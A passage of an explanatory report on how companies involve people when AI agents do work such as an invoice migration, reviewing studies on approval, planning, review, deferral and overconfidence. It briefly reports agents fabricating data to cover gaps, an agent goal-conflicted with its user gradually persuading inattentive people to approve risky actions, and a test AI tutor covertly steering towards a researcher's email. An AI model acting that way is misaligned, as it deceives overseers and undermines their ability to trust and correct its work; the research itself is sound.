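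The names of the roles can be confusing because, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, some scales describe the agent's role and others the user's. In Feng's scheme, a "consultant" is a person advising an agent that leads the work, but in an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, it is an AI system that a person calls on for help. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng's version and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

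Feng and colleagues propose a test of how much user involvement an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, it tries again with a user who can approve or reject its proposals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it reaches the threshold. The researchers have only sketched this test, and its result would depend on the choice of tasks. An agent that handled a thousand ordinary invoices alone would be assigned a high level of autonomy, but it could still mishandle the packaging supplier case.

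The five roles describe how much the user is involved, but a company also has to decide when to involve people and who starts the conversation. Six common arrangements differ on these two points.

### Approving each action

The most cautious arrangement requires a person to approve every tool call before it runs. The agent asks to open the old database, and the bookkeeper allows it. The agent then asks to read the list of suppliers, to create a test record, and so on.

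The best argument for this arrangement is that a person can stop a harmful action before it happens. If the agent asks to delete the old records before anyone has checked the new ones, the bookkeeper can refuse. Feng and colleagues recommend keeping the user firmly in charge where mistakes have serious consequences, the work requires expertise, and leaving people out could create legal problems. They say this arrangement also suits people learning or practising a skill.

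But in their operator role the user also plans the work. Someone who only approves requests leaves most of the framing to the agent, because the agent decides what to request next. The bookkeeper is most likely to notice the odd supplier, since she knows what the C means, but approving requests gives her little chance to do so. If she had to approve each record separately, at five seconds each, she would need almost 28 hours and would probably stop reading carefully long before she reached a credit note. If the agent wrote a single script to copy everything, she would see only one command, and it would look sensible.

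The approver therefore misses an action that looks harmless but rests on a false assumption. A different approver, such as a technician who has never paid the packaging supplier, could not catch the error even with unlimited time.

### Agreeing on a plan first

The agent can instead inspect both systems and write a plan before it changes anything. The plan might be to match the fields in the two systems, convert the dates, copy the records, compare the totals and turn on automatic payments. The bookkeeper edits the plan, and the agent then carries it out without asking about each step.

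In this arrangement, the person and the agent frame the task together while changes are still easy to make. The person can also use this step to pass on what they know. The agents that Singh and colleagues tested recovered most of their lost performance once they had information about what had changed, so this agent might need only one sentence about invoice numbers ending in C.

A broader argument also supports keeping people at the planning stage. In his 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, executing it and delivering the result. He estimates that execution, which AI is shrinking, was only about a third of the work to begin with. He argues that AI is not shrinking the deciding part, which includes understanding what customers need and writing a specification. If he is right, reviewing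 a plan puts people where they still contribute most.

Whether the bookkeeper notices the odd supplier depends on what the plan reminds her of. A line such as "copy the amount field" probably won't remind her of the credits, but "turn on automatic payments" might, because it affects something she does by hand. A plan that listed the agent's assumptions, including "every record is a bill", would give her an even better chance, but the agent can only list the assumptions it knows it is making.

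Agreeing on a plan in advance doesn't prevent errors that neither party foresees, and some facts emerge only once the work has started. If the agent finds a strange record halfway through, it may follow the plan when it should reopen the discussion. Feng and colleagues' collaborator and consultant roles reduce this problem because the user and agent keep talking after the plan is settled, but these roles take more of the user's time.

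### Reviewing the finished work

In a third arrangement, the company describes the result it wants, the agent does the whole migration, and someone checks it at the end. A person defines the job only in the initial request, and the agent decides whatever the request leaves open.

This works best when a mistake does no damage before the review. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan suggests that how well agents work in an area depends largely on how much harm their errors do there. He finds research tools more useful than shopping agents, because a research tool produces a report, while a shopping agent takes costly actions in the world. A person can discard a bad report but may not be able to return a bad purchase. The company could make its migration safer by having the agent fill a copy of the new system, with payments turned off until the review is complete.

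The bookkeeper or an auditor could then notice the odd supplier, but the usual checks would not reveal it. Both systems would contain 20,000 records, and their totals would match because both would store the credits as positive numbers.

A random sample would not help much either. If there are 30 credit notes among the 20,000 records, the probability that a sample of 100 contains at least one is:

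1 − (1 − 30 ÷ 20,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 14%

The reviewer would also have to recognise the credit note on sight. A better check would use evidence from outside both systems. The bank statements, for example, would show that the company had regularly paid the packaging supplier less than the recorded invoices required.

The company might also have another agent do the review. *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (Naik, Toombs and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 developers at Microsoft who worked with groups of agents. The developers described these groups as teams, with agents in roles such as assistant and reviewer, but said that errors spread from one agent to another. A reviewing agent that received only the old records and the new ones could easily repeat the assumption that every record is a bill. A result review, whether by a person or an agent, misses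 an error when it relies on the same mistaken assumption as the work.

### Asking when unsure

The agent can also work alone and defer to a person when it cannot settle something. This is close to Feng and colleagues' approver role. Before the migration starts, the bookkeeper says which steps need her approval, such as logging in to the bank. The agent then frames the task, carries it out and contacts her only for those approvals or when it gets stuck.

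Feng and colleagues consider this ideal for work that involves many small decisions. A migration involves many, such as how to format a telephone number or what to do with an empty field. Asking a person about each one would tire them and achieve little, because most mistakes would be easy to fix. If the agent asked at the right moments, the company would get nearly all the speed of full automation and still use the bookkeeper's knowledge for the decisions that needed it.

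It is hard for the agent to recognise when it should ask for help. A missing password stops the agent, so it has to ask. A credit note from the packaging supplier doesn't stop it, because the number fits the amount field and the import succeeds. Only the agent can notice this problem, and to do so it would have to investigate why some of the supplier's invoice numbers end in C.

Even then, it might not ask, just as the GPT-5.5 agent reported the zero counts from the log files despite flagging them as suspicious. This arrangement also misses mistakes the agent makes confidently, which nobody notices until the supplier or an accountant finds them.

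Feng and colleagues say that the approver role still has unsolved problems, including how an agent can know when to seek approval. Users who rarely hear from an agent may also pay less attention when it does contact them. The researchers worry that an agent whose goals conflict with the user's could gradually persuade an inattentive person to approve risky actions.

### Sorting the tasks in advance

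The company could divide the suppliers before the work begins, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent to flag its own uncertainty. The agent would move the standard accounts, and the bookkeeper would move the rest. Of the six arrangements, this is the most similar to Fitts's list, but it sorts individual cases as well as general skills.

The case for sorting tasks depends on how an agent fails. Narayanan points out that an agent with 70% accuracy may succeed every time on 70% of the tasks and fail on the others, or it may have a 30% chance of failing on any task. With 1,000 tasks, the first kind of agent could do 700 unsupervised, if someone could identify which 700. The second kind would make about 300 errors scattered unpredictably across the set, so sorting would achieve nothing.

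Narayanan says none of the agent benchmarks his team examined separated these two cases. The team measured reliability directly for models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose greatly, but reliability, which includes consistency and the ability to cope with small changes, rose by only five or ten percentage points. A company that wants to sort tasks therefore needs to run each case several times to see whether the agent fails on the same ones every time.

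Here a person does the framing before the agent starts, by choosing what to sort by. That choice determines whether anyone notices that the packaging supplier is unusual. If the company sorts by currency or invoice size, the supplier looks standard and goes to the agent. If it compares each supplier's recorded invoices with the payments the bank made, the packaging account stands out and goes to the bookkeeper.

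The error that gets missed is an unusual case sorted with the ordinary ones, where nobody expects it. Dekker and Woods's objection applies here too. A bookkeeper who handles only the exceptions sees far fewer normal accounts, which changes the experience she uses to judge what is normal.

### Letting the agent lead

In all the arrangements so far, people supervise the agent or assign it work. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reverses this by having the agent manage the project and call on people for particular contributions, much as it would call on a search engine. The system borrows the format of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of telling an agent what each software tool can do and how to call it.

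The agent first receives a profile of the person, based on a short questionnaire. The profile covers capabilities, such as creativity or skill at a task; information, such as private knowledge and personal preferences; and authority, meaning the decisions the person wants to keep. The agent then breaks the job into smaller and smaller steps and labels each one as its own or as needing the person. When a step needs the person, the agent asks a specific question and uses the answer to continue.

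Tang, Peng and colleagues argue that the agent should coordinate the work. They start from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which adding a person often made the results worse when the AI system was stronger than the person. They suspect this is partly because people are left to coordinate the work. People lose track of constraints and spend effort on writing instructions and checking replies. If the agent coordinates, they can concentrate on the decisions that need them.

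To test this, the researchers recruited 33 people and excluded one because of a system error. Of the remaining 32, half planned trips and half wrote story outlines. One trip was a three-day journey for four people from Las Vegas to Santa Maria on a budget of $3,700. Each participant did two comparable 15-minute tasks, one led by the agent and one they led themselves with an ordinary chat assistant. The order varied between participants, and both the agent and the chat assistant used GPT-4o with the same subject-specific tools.

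A program checked the travel plans against the budget and other constraints. A language model scored the stories, and 20 people who had not taken part also compared them in pairs.

| Measure | Person leads | Agent leads |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plans: accuracy (%) | 72.7 | 86.7 |
| Stories: score from a language model | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| Stories: share of comparisons won with human raters (%) | 37.1 | 61.1 |
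| Stories: reported mental effort (lower is easier) | 87.9 | 70.6 |

Mental effort also fell in travel planning, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the agent-led version easier to use in both tasks, and one said it "did the dirty work".

These are substantial improvements, but the experiment does not show that they came from putting the agent in charge. The agent-led version also divided the work into steps, guided people through them and followed detailed rules about how to communicate, including when to offer encouragement. Participants credited much of the benefit to the clear steps, which a person-led system could also offer. The researchers also did not test the agent alone, so the results cannot show whether involving people improved the work.

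The experiment was small, with 16 people per task, and the paper reports only the statistically significant differences among many measures. GPT-4o is also well behind the leading models of 2026, which may coordinate work better or need less help from people. Some participants felt "carried along" by the agent's guidance, and the researchers suggest adding checkpoints where people can reassert control.

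For the invoices, an agent-led system would do most of the framing. One advantage over an agent that asks only when it is unsure is that it can consult the bookkeeper because her profile lists private knowledge about suppliers, even if nothing in the records looks wrong. A question such as "Do you handle any of these suppliers differently?" would probably bring out the rule about credit notes. The bookkeeper could notice the problem for the agent, but only if its question was broad enough to prompt her.

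If the agent asked only whether she preferred to group invoices by month or by supplier, the credits would go unnoticed because nobody had asked about them. The travel experiment does not test this danger, because its program could check the plans only against constraints the researchers already knew. Tang, Peng and colleagues stress that calling a person a tool does not reduce that person's authority or responsibility. But someone who sees only the agent's questions may be responsible for a project they do not fully understand.

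### General, high-stakes and automated

How much human involvement a company needs also depends on what else it wants from the agent. Narayanan argued in his keynote that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose (people can instruct it to do many kinds of work), being usable where the stakes are high, and being automated. He reasons that general-purpose agents are still too unreliable to leave unsupervised when errors are serious.

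He treats this as an empirical claim that a good counterexample could overturn. He first posted it about a year before the keynote and says he has still not seen a convincing example of a deployed agent with all three properties. He thinks more reliable agents could change that, or a new safeguard such as insurance against their mistakes. But the keynote does not define how high the stakes must be, or how little supervision counts as automation, so people could disagree about whether a particular agent refutes the claim.

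The company moving its invoices has a general-purpose agent for a job that affects real payments. It could give up full automation by having people approve actions, decide the plan or review the result. It could lower the stakes by keeping the agent's work in a copy of the system until someone has compared it with the bank statements. Or it could give up generality and pay a programmer to write a conventional program for this one migration. That program would behave the same way every time, but it would contain the same mistake if the programmer had never heard of the packaging supplier's credits.

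## When do a person and an agent together beat either alone?

A person working with an agent may do better than the person alone but worse than the agent alone. Complementarity is a stronger result, in which the two together beat whichever is better alone. MIT Sloan's article *When humans and AI work best together* calls this "synergy" and uses "augmentation" when the combination merely beats the person alone. The company moving its invoices needs to know which it has. Even if the bookkeeper does better with the agent than without it, the company might do better still by leaving the whole job to the agent.

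In the simplest arrangement, the person and the agent each answer every case separately, and someone picks one of the two answers. Together they beat either alone only if they make mistakes on different cases and whoever picks can tell whose answer to take.

### Ten supplier accounts

Suppose the agent, the bookkeeper and a trainee each decide how to treat the same ten supplier accounts.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct |
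|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 8 |
| Bookkeeper | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 7 |
| Trainee | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 7 |

The bookkeeper and the trainee are equally accurate, but only the bookkeeper can improve on the agent. She is right on accounts 9 and 10, where the agent is wrong, so someone who always picked the correct answer from hers and the agent's would get all ten right. The trainee is also wrong on those two accounts, so someone picking between the trainee's answers and the agent's could get at most eight, the same as the agent alone.

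Picking well is harder than it looks. The agent and the bookkeeper disagree on accounts 6 to 10, and the agent is right on three of those five. Someone who tossed a coin for each disagreement would average 7.5 correct accounts overall, which is worse than using the agent alone. To beat the agent, the picker has to be right on at least four of the five. More generally:

gain over the agent alone = agent errors the person corrects − correct agent answers the person spoils

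If the bookkeeper corrects accounts 9 and 10 but wrongly overrules the agent on account 6, the gain is one account.

People often give an AI system's answer too much or too little weight relative to their own. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, interviews Alex Moehring, a management researcher who studied programs that classify statements and medical images. In one of his experiments, more than 225 radiologists judged chest X-rays. The program alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but seeing its assessments did not improve their accuracy on average. Confident assessments made the radiologists more accurate, and uncertain ones made them less accurate.

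Moehring found that the radiologists gave the program's assessment too little weight. They also treated it as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had examined. Two readers of the same X-ray can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In his other experiment, fact-checkers sometimes overruled a program that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true, mainly because they overestimated the value of their own information.

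### The average result before agents

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and July 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone.

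The researchers measured the shortfall with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. The average g was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from the combination would beat one from the better party about 44% of the time. The loss was modest, but it contradicts the common assumption that working together improves results.

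The result depended on who was stronger. Where people outperformed the AI system, adding it to their work produced gains. Where the AI system outperformed people, adding a person produced losses. MIT Sloan gives an example of each:

| Task | People alone (%) | AI alone (%) | Together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |

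Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, suggests that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI system. People who could barely recognise a fake review had little basis for deciding when the program was wrong about one.

The kind of task also mattered. Combinations tended to lose on decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis, and to do better at creating things, such as text or images. The evidence on creation is thinner, since only about 10% of the papers covered it.

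Almost all of this research predates agents. The last studies in the meta-analysis came out eight months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In most of the studies, people made a decision with help from an AI system, which is very different from handing over a long job and stepping in occasionally.

A newer estimate also finds that the combination does worse than the better party alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to find new experiments, extract their results and update the average. It currently puts the difference at −0.35, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.18. This doesn't show that combinations are getting worse, because the two estimates have overlapping intervals and draw on different sets of studies.

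The average may also understate what people can learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind the original meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little opportunity to learn in which cases the AI system was reliable. People and AI systems together did somewhat better in studies that told participants whether their answers were right. Explanations from the AI system were associated with gains when participants also received this feedback, and with losses when they did not. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences among the studies could explain the pattern.

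### Consultants with GPT-4

A 2023 experiment with management consultants showed that the benefit of using AI could vary sharply between tasks that look similar. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*). Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute notes in *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) that almost no rigorous field evidence existed when the working paper appeared.

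The consultants did one of two kinds of work. The first was a creative product assignment with 18 parts, which was within GPT-4's abilities. Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the parts, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that was 40% higher in quality.

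The second was a business case that the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. To solve it, a consultant had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with evidence from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

The gains on the creative work show only augmentation, meaning that people did better with GPT-4 than without it, because no group consisted of GPT-4 alone. The Human Tool experiment on trips and stories also lacked an AI-only group. The business case is a reason for caution about the meta-analysis's general pattern. The consultants were strong at this task, but GPT-4 made them less accurate, presumably because some accepted a plausible wrong answer. The experiment cannot show how often this happens in ordinary consulting, since the researchers chose the case for its difficulty,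 and newer models might well solve it.

### Picking the right answer with a newer model

In a 2026 preprint, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested both conditions for complementarity. They collected 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception detection. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and at least three members of the public answered it separately.

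On the 952 questions in the main test, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The researchers tried several rules for choosing between the two answers. The simplest used the people's answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. The best rules raised accuracy to 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone.

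One reason was that people and the model made many of the same mistakes. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would therefore have raised accuracy to about 78%. The rules achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain, mainly because the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

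In one set of those questions, participants had to say whether an AI tutor was pursuing a hidden aim. People tended to catch social manipulation, such as a conversation that gradually steered towards getting a researcher's email address, while the model tended to catch technical threats, such as suspicious links. Their mistakes barely overlapped, so choosing well between their answers could have avoided many errors, but the confidence scores didn't indicate which answer to use.

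Xu and colleagues also tried to help people improve on the model's answers. They selected questions where the model had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But most of the improvement was on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it got wrong, the gain was small enough to be due to chance, and people adopted a wrong suggestion 61% of the time.

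In another version, the model split each question into smaller ones and sent people the parts it was unsure about. This helped with some factual and reading questions but failed on every deception question. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model wrote questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Because the model had framed the task wrongly before it asked for help, people never received the relevant question.

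The experiment was too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points reliably. It also used only one fairly small model and people without specialist training. Experts might have corrected more of the model's mistakes.

### Building one answer together

A person and an agent can split a job, with one deciding how to approach it and the other carrying it out, so that each handles a step the other would get wrong. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested this on programming tasks with 45 students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each attempted two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, an agent built into a code editor, with an hour for each task. The agent also attempted 450 versions of the tasks without a person. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed every test, with the agent alone running on Claude Sonnet 4.

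| Difficulty | People alone | Agent alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36.7 | 1.3 | 43.3 |
| Medium | 13.3 | 0.7 | 26.7 |
| Hard | 6.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 |
| All tasks | 18.9 | 0.7 | 31.1 |

People passed 17 of their 90 attempts alone (18.9%) and 28 of 90 with the agent (31.1%), while the agent alone passed 0.7%. Picking between separate answers cannot explain this complementarity, because the combined rate would have been at most 19.6% even if the people and the agent had always succeeded on different tasks and someone had always picked correctly. The additional successes must have come from work that neither would have completed alone.

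In one task, the participant had to write a program for a puzzle in which matching pieces disappear from a grid and the remaining pieces fall. The instructions omitted the rule for empty columns but referred to an old prototype that contained it. The prototype's method was far too slow for the real data. Working alone, the agent copied the slow method. The participant recognised the prototype as a distraction and told the agent to use a faster strategy. The agent then suggested an improvement to that strategy and wrote about 200 lines of code, which the participant checked.

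Luo and colleagues found that in many of the successes on medium and hard tasks, the person resolved what was unclear and set the direction, and the agent refined the approach and wrote most of the code. On easy tasks, people could often solve the main problem themselves, so the agent mostly saved them time.

Pairs failed in two ways. Some people accepted the agent's first, wrong interpretation, and both pursued it. For example, some pairs adopted the slow method from an old program without questioning it. Other people had a sound idea but handed over too much too soon, for example by letting the agent work on the wrong approach for more than 40 minutes of the hour allowed before looking at the result.

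These results do not measure how often programmers need to work with an agent. The researchers accepted a task only if a standard model solved no more than 5% of its versions and no other leading model solved more than 10%, so the agent's score was close to zero by design. They also added enough tedious coding to slow down anyone working alone. The participants were young, and most were still studying. The models date from mid-2025, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that newer agents may solve some of these tasks without help.

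### A few well-timed hints

People may not need to be involved throughout. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from a contest in which players analyse deliberately vulnerable programs and files to find hidden pieces of text. One agent had solved 12 of the 17 challenges by itself. Its developers returned to the five it had failed, watched it work and gave occasional hints. It solved two more, raising its score from 4,900 points to 5,700.

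One of these challenges involved a program that needed a graphical display, but the agent had only a command line. On its first attempt, the agent used up its entire budget trying to start the program. On the second, a person told it to stop and read the program's code instead. The person also supplied a list of common passwords that a firewall had stopped the agent from downloading, and later prompted it to examine more of the code. The agent did the remaining analysis and recovered the hidden text.

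The developers' hints corrected the agent's approach and gave it a file it could not get on its own. But there was no comparison group, so the agent might have solved one or both challenges on a second attempt without hints. Its developers may also be unusually good at recognising when it is stuck.

### Agents on professional work

Outside programming, agents and people seem to work differently enough to make different mistakes. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities, used records of computer activity to compare the steps each took in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Agents wrote programs for almost everything, including visual design, which people usually do by hand on the screen.

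The agents' work was also of lower quality, and they often made up data or misused advanced tools to cover gaps. Invented data make it especially hard to decide whether to take the person's answer or the agent's. If an agent can't read a receipt and enters a plausible amount, the expense table looks complete, and a reviewer has no obvious reason to check the receipt. The agents were working alone, so this finding doesn't show how good the work would be if people and agents divided the steps.

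*CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 93 workers in the United States, recruited through a freelancing site, as they worked with AI agents on tasks from their own occupations, such as producing a spreadsheet or a slide presentation. Before each session, the researchers randomly paired the worker with one of five agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so the same person could work with several. AI graders scored the results of 386 sessions, and the researchers compared these with the same agents' unaided work on the same tasks.

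The researchers divided the workers into quarters by their estimated contribution. Workers in the top quarter beat the unaided agent 74% of the time, and those in the bottom quarter only 27%. This suggests that some people help much more than others. But the estimates were based on scores from the same sessions, so workers who happened to do well were more likely to be in the top quarter. With about four sessions per worker, luck could explain a good part of the difference.

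In the session logs, workers who showed more signs of skilled AI use tended to get better results, with a correlation of 0.26, while the number of messages they sent made almost no difference. An agent's score when working alone was also a poor guide to how well it would do with a person. Of the three agents that worked through a command line, Gemini CLI scored highest alone and Claude Code lowest, but Claude Code ranked first with people and Gemini CLI last. Their solo scores differed by only about two points, so the reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. The study had no sessions in which people worked alone, so it can show that some workers improved on an agent's results, but not that a pair beat both the agent alone and the person alone.

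### Framing, correction and missing information

In the successful pairs, the person contributed something the agent lacked while there was still time to use it. In the *CentaurEval* puzzle, the participant mainly framed the problem, deciding what the prototype was good for and what kind of solution to write. In the cybersecurity challenge, the person mainly corrected the agent, and also supplied a file it could not download. Singh and colleagues gave agents only information, telling them exactly what had changed in their command-line tasks, and the agents recovered most of their lost performance.

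No experiment has compared these three contributions on the same tasks, so we don't yet know which matters most. They also overlap. For example, telling an agent that "C" marks a credit note gives it information and also changes its job from copying amounts to working out what the company owes.

The agent sometimes supplied the framing. In *CentaurEval*, 23 of the 45 participants said that the agent had suggested a fundamentally different approach, including 12 of the 15 who performed best. These are participants' own reports, and strong programmers may have been better at recognising a good suggestion. Still, the results do not support a rule that the person should do all the thinking. The successful participants used the agent's ideas but kept judging whether the work was going in the right direction.

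### If the agents keep improving

The advantage of pairing a person with an agent could be temporary. As models improve, the agent makes fewer errors that a person can correct and gives more correct answers that a person can spoil. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 accounts, and a reviewer catches every error but wrongly changes one in a hundred of the correct answers. If the agent gets 900 accounts right, the reviewer corrects 100 and spoils nine, a gain of 91. If the agent gets 990 right, the reviewer corrects ten and spoils about ten, so the gain disappears. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when an AI system was already better than the person, the two together did worse on average than the system alone.

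This is a good argument against having people recheck everything a strong agent does, but it applies less well to information the agent doesn't have access to. The bookkeeper's rule about credit notes was never written down, so even a better model would start without it. The model might infer the rule from the bank statements or get it from her. In the second case she still supplies the missing fact, but answering one question takes far less of her time than checking 1,000 accounts.

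A person also has to say what the company wants. However well an agent reasons, it can't know for certain whether a manager would rather delay a payment or risk paying twice unless someone has expressed a preference. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that oversight requires input from people to judge whether a model's behaviour matches their intentions.

Better agents may also allow pairs to take on harder work. In *CentaurEval*, the agent alone solved none of the hard tasks, yet people's success rate on them more than tripled when they used it. But if agents learn to interpret unclear requirements, they may eventually do those tasks alone, and people may not always find harder ones they can contribute to.

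None of the experiments with pairs described here used GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of autumn 2026, so a company cannot use their scores to judge whether a pair would do best today. MIT Sloan reports that many organisations overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommends randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together. For the invoices, the company could compare all three on a few hundred accounts whose correct treatment it already knows, including some with credit notes. It would learn most by testing the agent both with and without the bookkeeper's written notes. If the agent with her notes did as well as the pair, the company would know that it needed her information more than her corrections.

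## Who notices that a case is unfamiliar?

Unless a person checks everything an agent does, either the agent or a person has to pick out the cases that need human attention. In the invoice migration, an agent that asks when unsure has to detect signs that the packaging supplier is unusual. A company that sorts accounts in advance has to choose a test that separates this supplier from the others, and an auditor who samples the results has to recognize a credit note.

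The agent seems the natural choice to notice unfamiliar cases, since it sees every record. To do this well, it must estimate accurately how likely it is to be right.

### When asking is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that the agent is right, L the loss from an error and a the cost of asking a person, and assume that the person always answers correctly. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. It should therefore ask when:

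(1 − p) × L > a

Suppose correcting a wrongly recorded invoice costs the company £100, and answering a question takes £5 of the bookkeeper's time. If p is the probability that the agent records the invoice correctly without asking, then asking and not asking have the same expected cost at p = 0.95, and the agent should ask whenever p is lower.

Now suppose the agent reports 97% confidence on a kind of case that it gets right 70% of the time. It estimates that acting alone has an expected loss of £3, less than the £5 cost of a question, so it does not ask. The true expected loss is £30.

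An agent can avoid this mistake and still be of little use. If it is right on 70% of cases and reports 0.70 every time, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning it matches the actual success rate. But with these costs, the agent would ask about every case. To save the bookkeeper any time, it must also report higher confidence on the cases it will get right. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

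### Agents' estimates of their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties on 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent attempted each task, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The estimating agent could read the files but not run code.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Average confidence in the finished work (%) | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after a search for bugs |
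|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 77 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 61 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their chances of success, and their estimates barely distinguished successes from failures. Gemini's estimates averaged 99% before it started work, so the £100 and £5 rule would hardly ever have triggered a request for help.

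All three models' estimates were slightly better before they saw the finished work than after, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be chance. In one task, which was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser, the estimating agent initially gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of an obscure setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a patch that looked tidy but was wrong.

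Telling the estimating agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence but about doubled the cost. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on the failed tasks than on the successful ones, which is what a company would want, but again the difference could have been due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell by nearly the same amount on both. A company could correct uniform overconfidence with a simple formula fitted to past results, but the correction would not help it decide which patches to check.

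Claude's confidence during the work was no better as a warning sign. Its average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and it fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded. Someone who stepped in whenever Claude lost confidence would have interrupted many runs that were going well.

These models are now several generations old, and an agent that can run tests may judge its work better. But the results are a good reason not to use an agent's own confidence estimate in the deferral rule until someone has compared it with the agent's track record.

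### Training agents to judge and to ask

Developers can train a model to give better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, state its confidence at every step of simulated household chores, text adventures and online shopping. The reward for each statement was:

1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and Y is 1 if the whole task eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent gets the highest average score under this formula by stating its confidence honestly. For a task with a true 70% chance of success, stating 0.97 scores 0.72 on average, while stating 0.70 scores 0.79.

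When Hathidara trained the model on recorded runs, its AUROC rose from near 0.5 to 0.68 on the chores, 0.72 on the adventures and 0.85 on the shopping. In a version that trained while doing the chores, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mostly learned to predict which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to detect whether a particular attempt was going well.

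Agents can also learn when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the data company Scale AI, gives coding agents tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that they discover only as they work. The score combines the share of questions that were useful (precision) with the share of the gaps that the agent asked about (recall):

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

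An agent that asks ten questions to cover three gaps has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.3, so it scores only 0.46. An agent therefore can't score well by asking about everything.

Leading agents that handled complete instructions well did very badly on these tasks. Some never suspected that anything was missing from the instructions, some expressed a lot of uncertainty but still made the error, and others asked questions too broad to be useful. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a version of this score improved its questions and its success rate, including on other kinds of task. That is encouraging because agents also need to ask questions in situations they haven't practised.

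### Does training in reasoning make models more cautious?

Most research on this topic uses models that answer questions but don't take actions. It measures abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer. In one example, a model is asked how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but isn't told the dog's weight.

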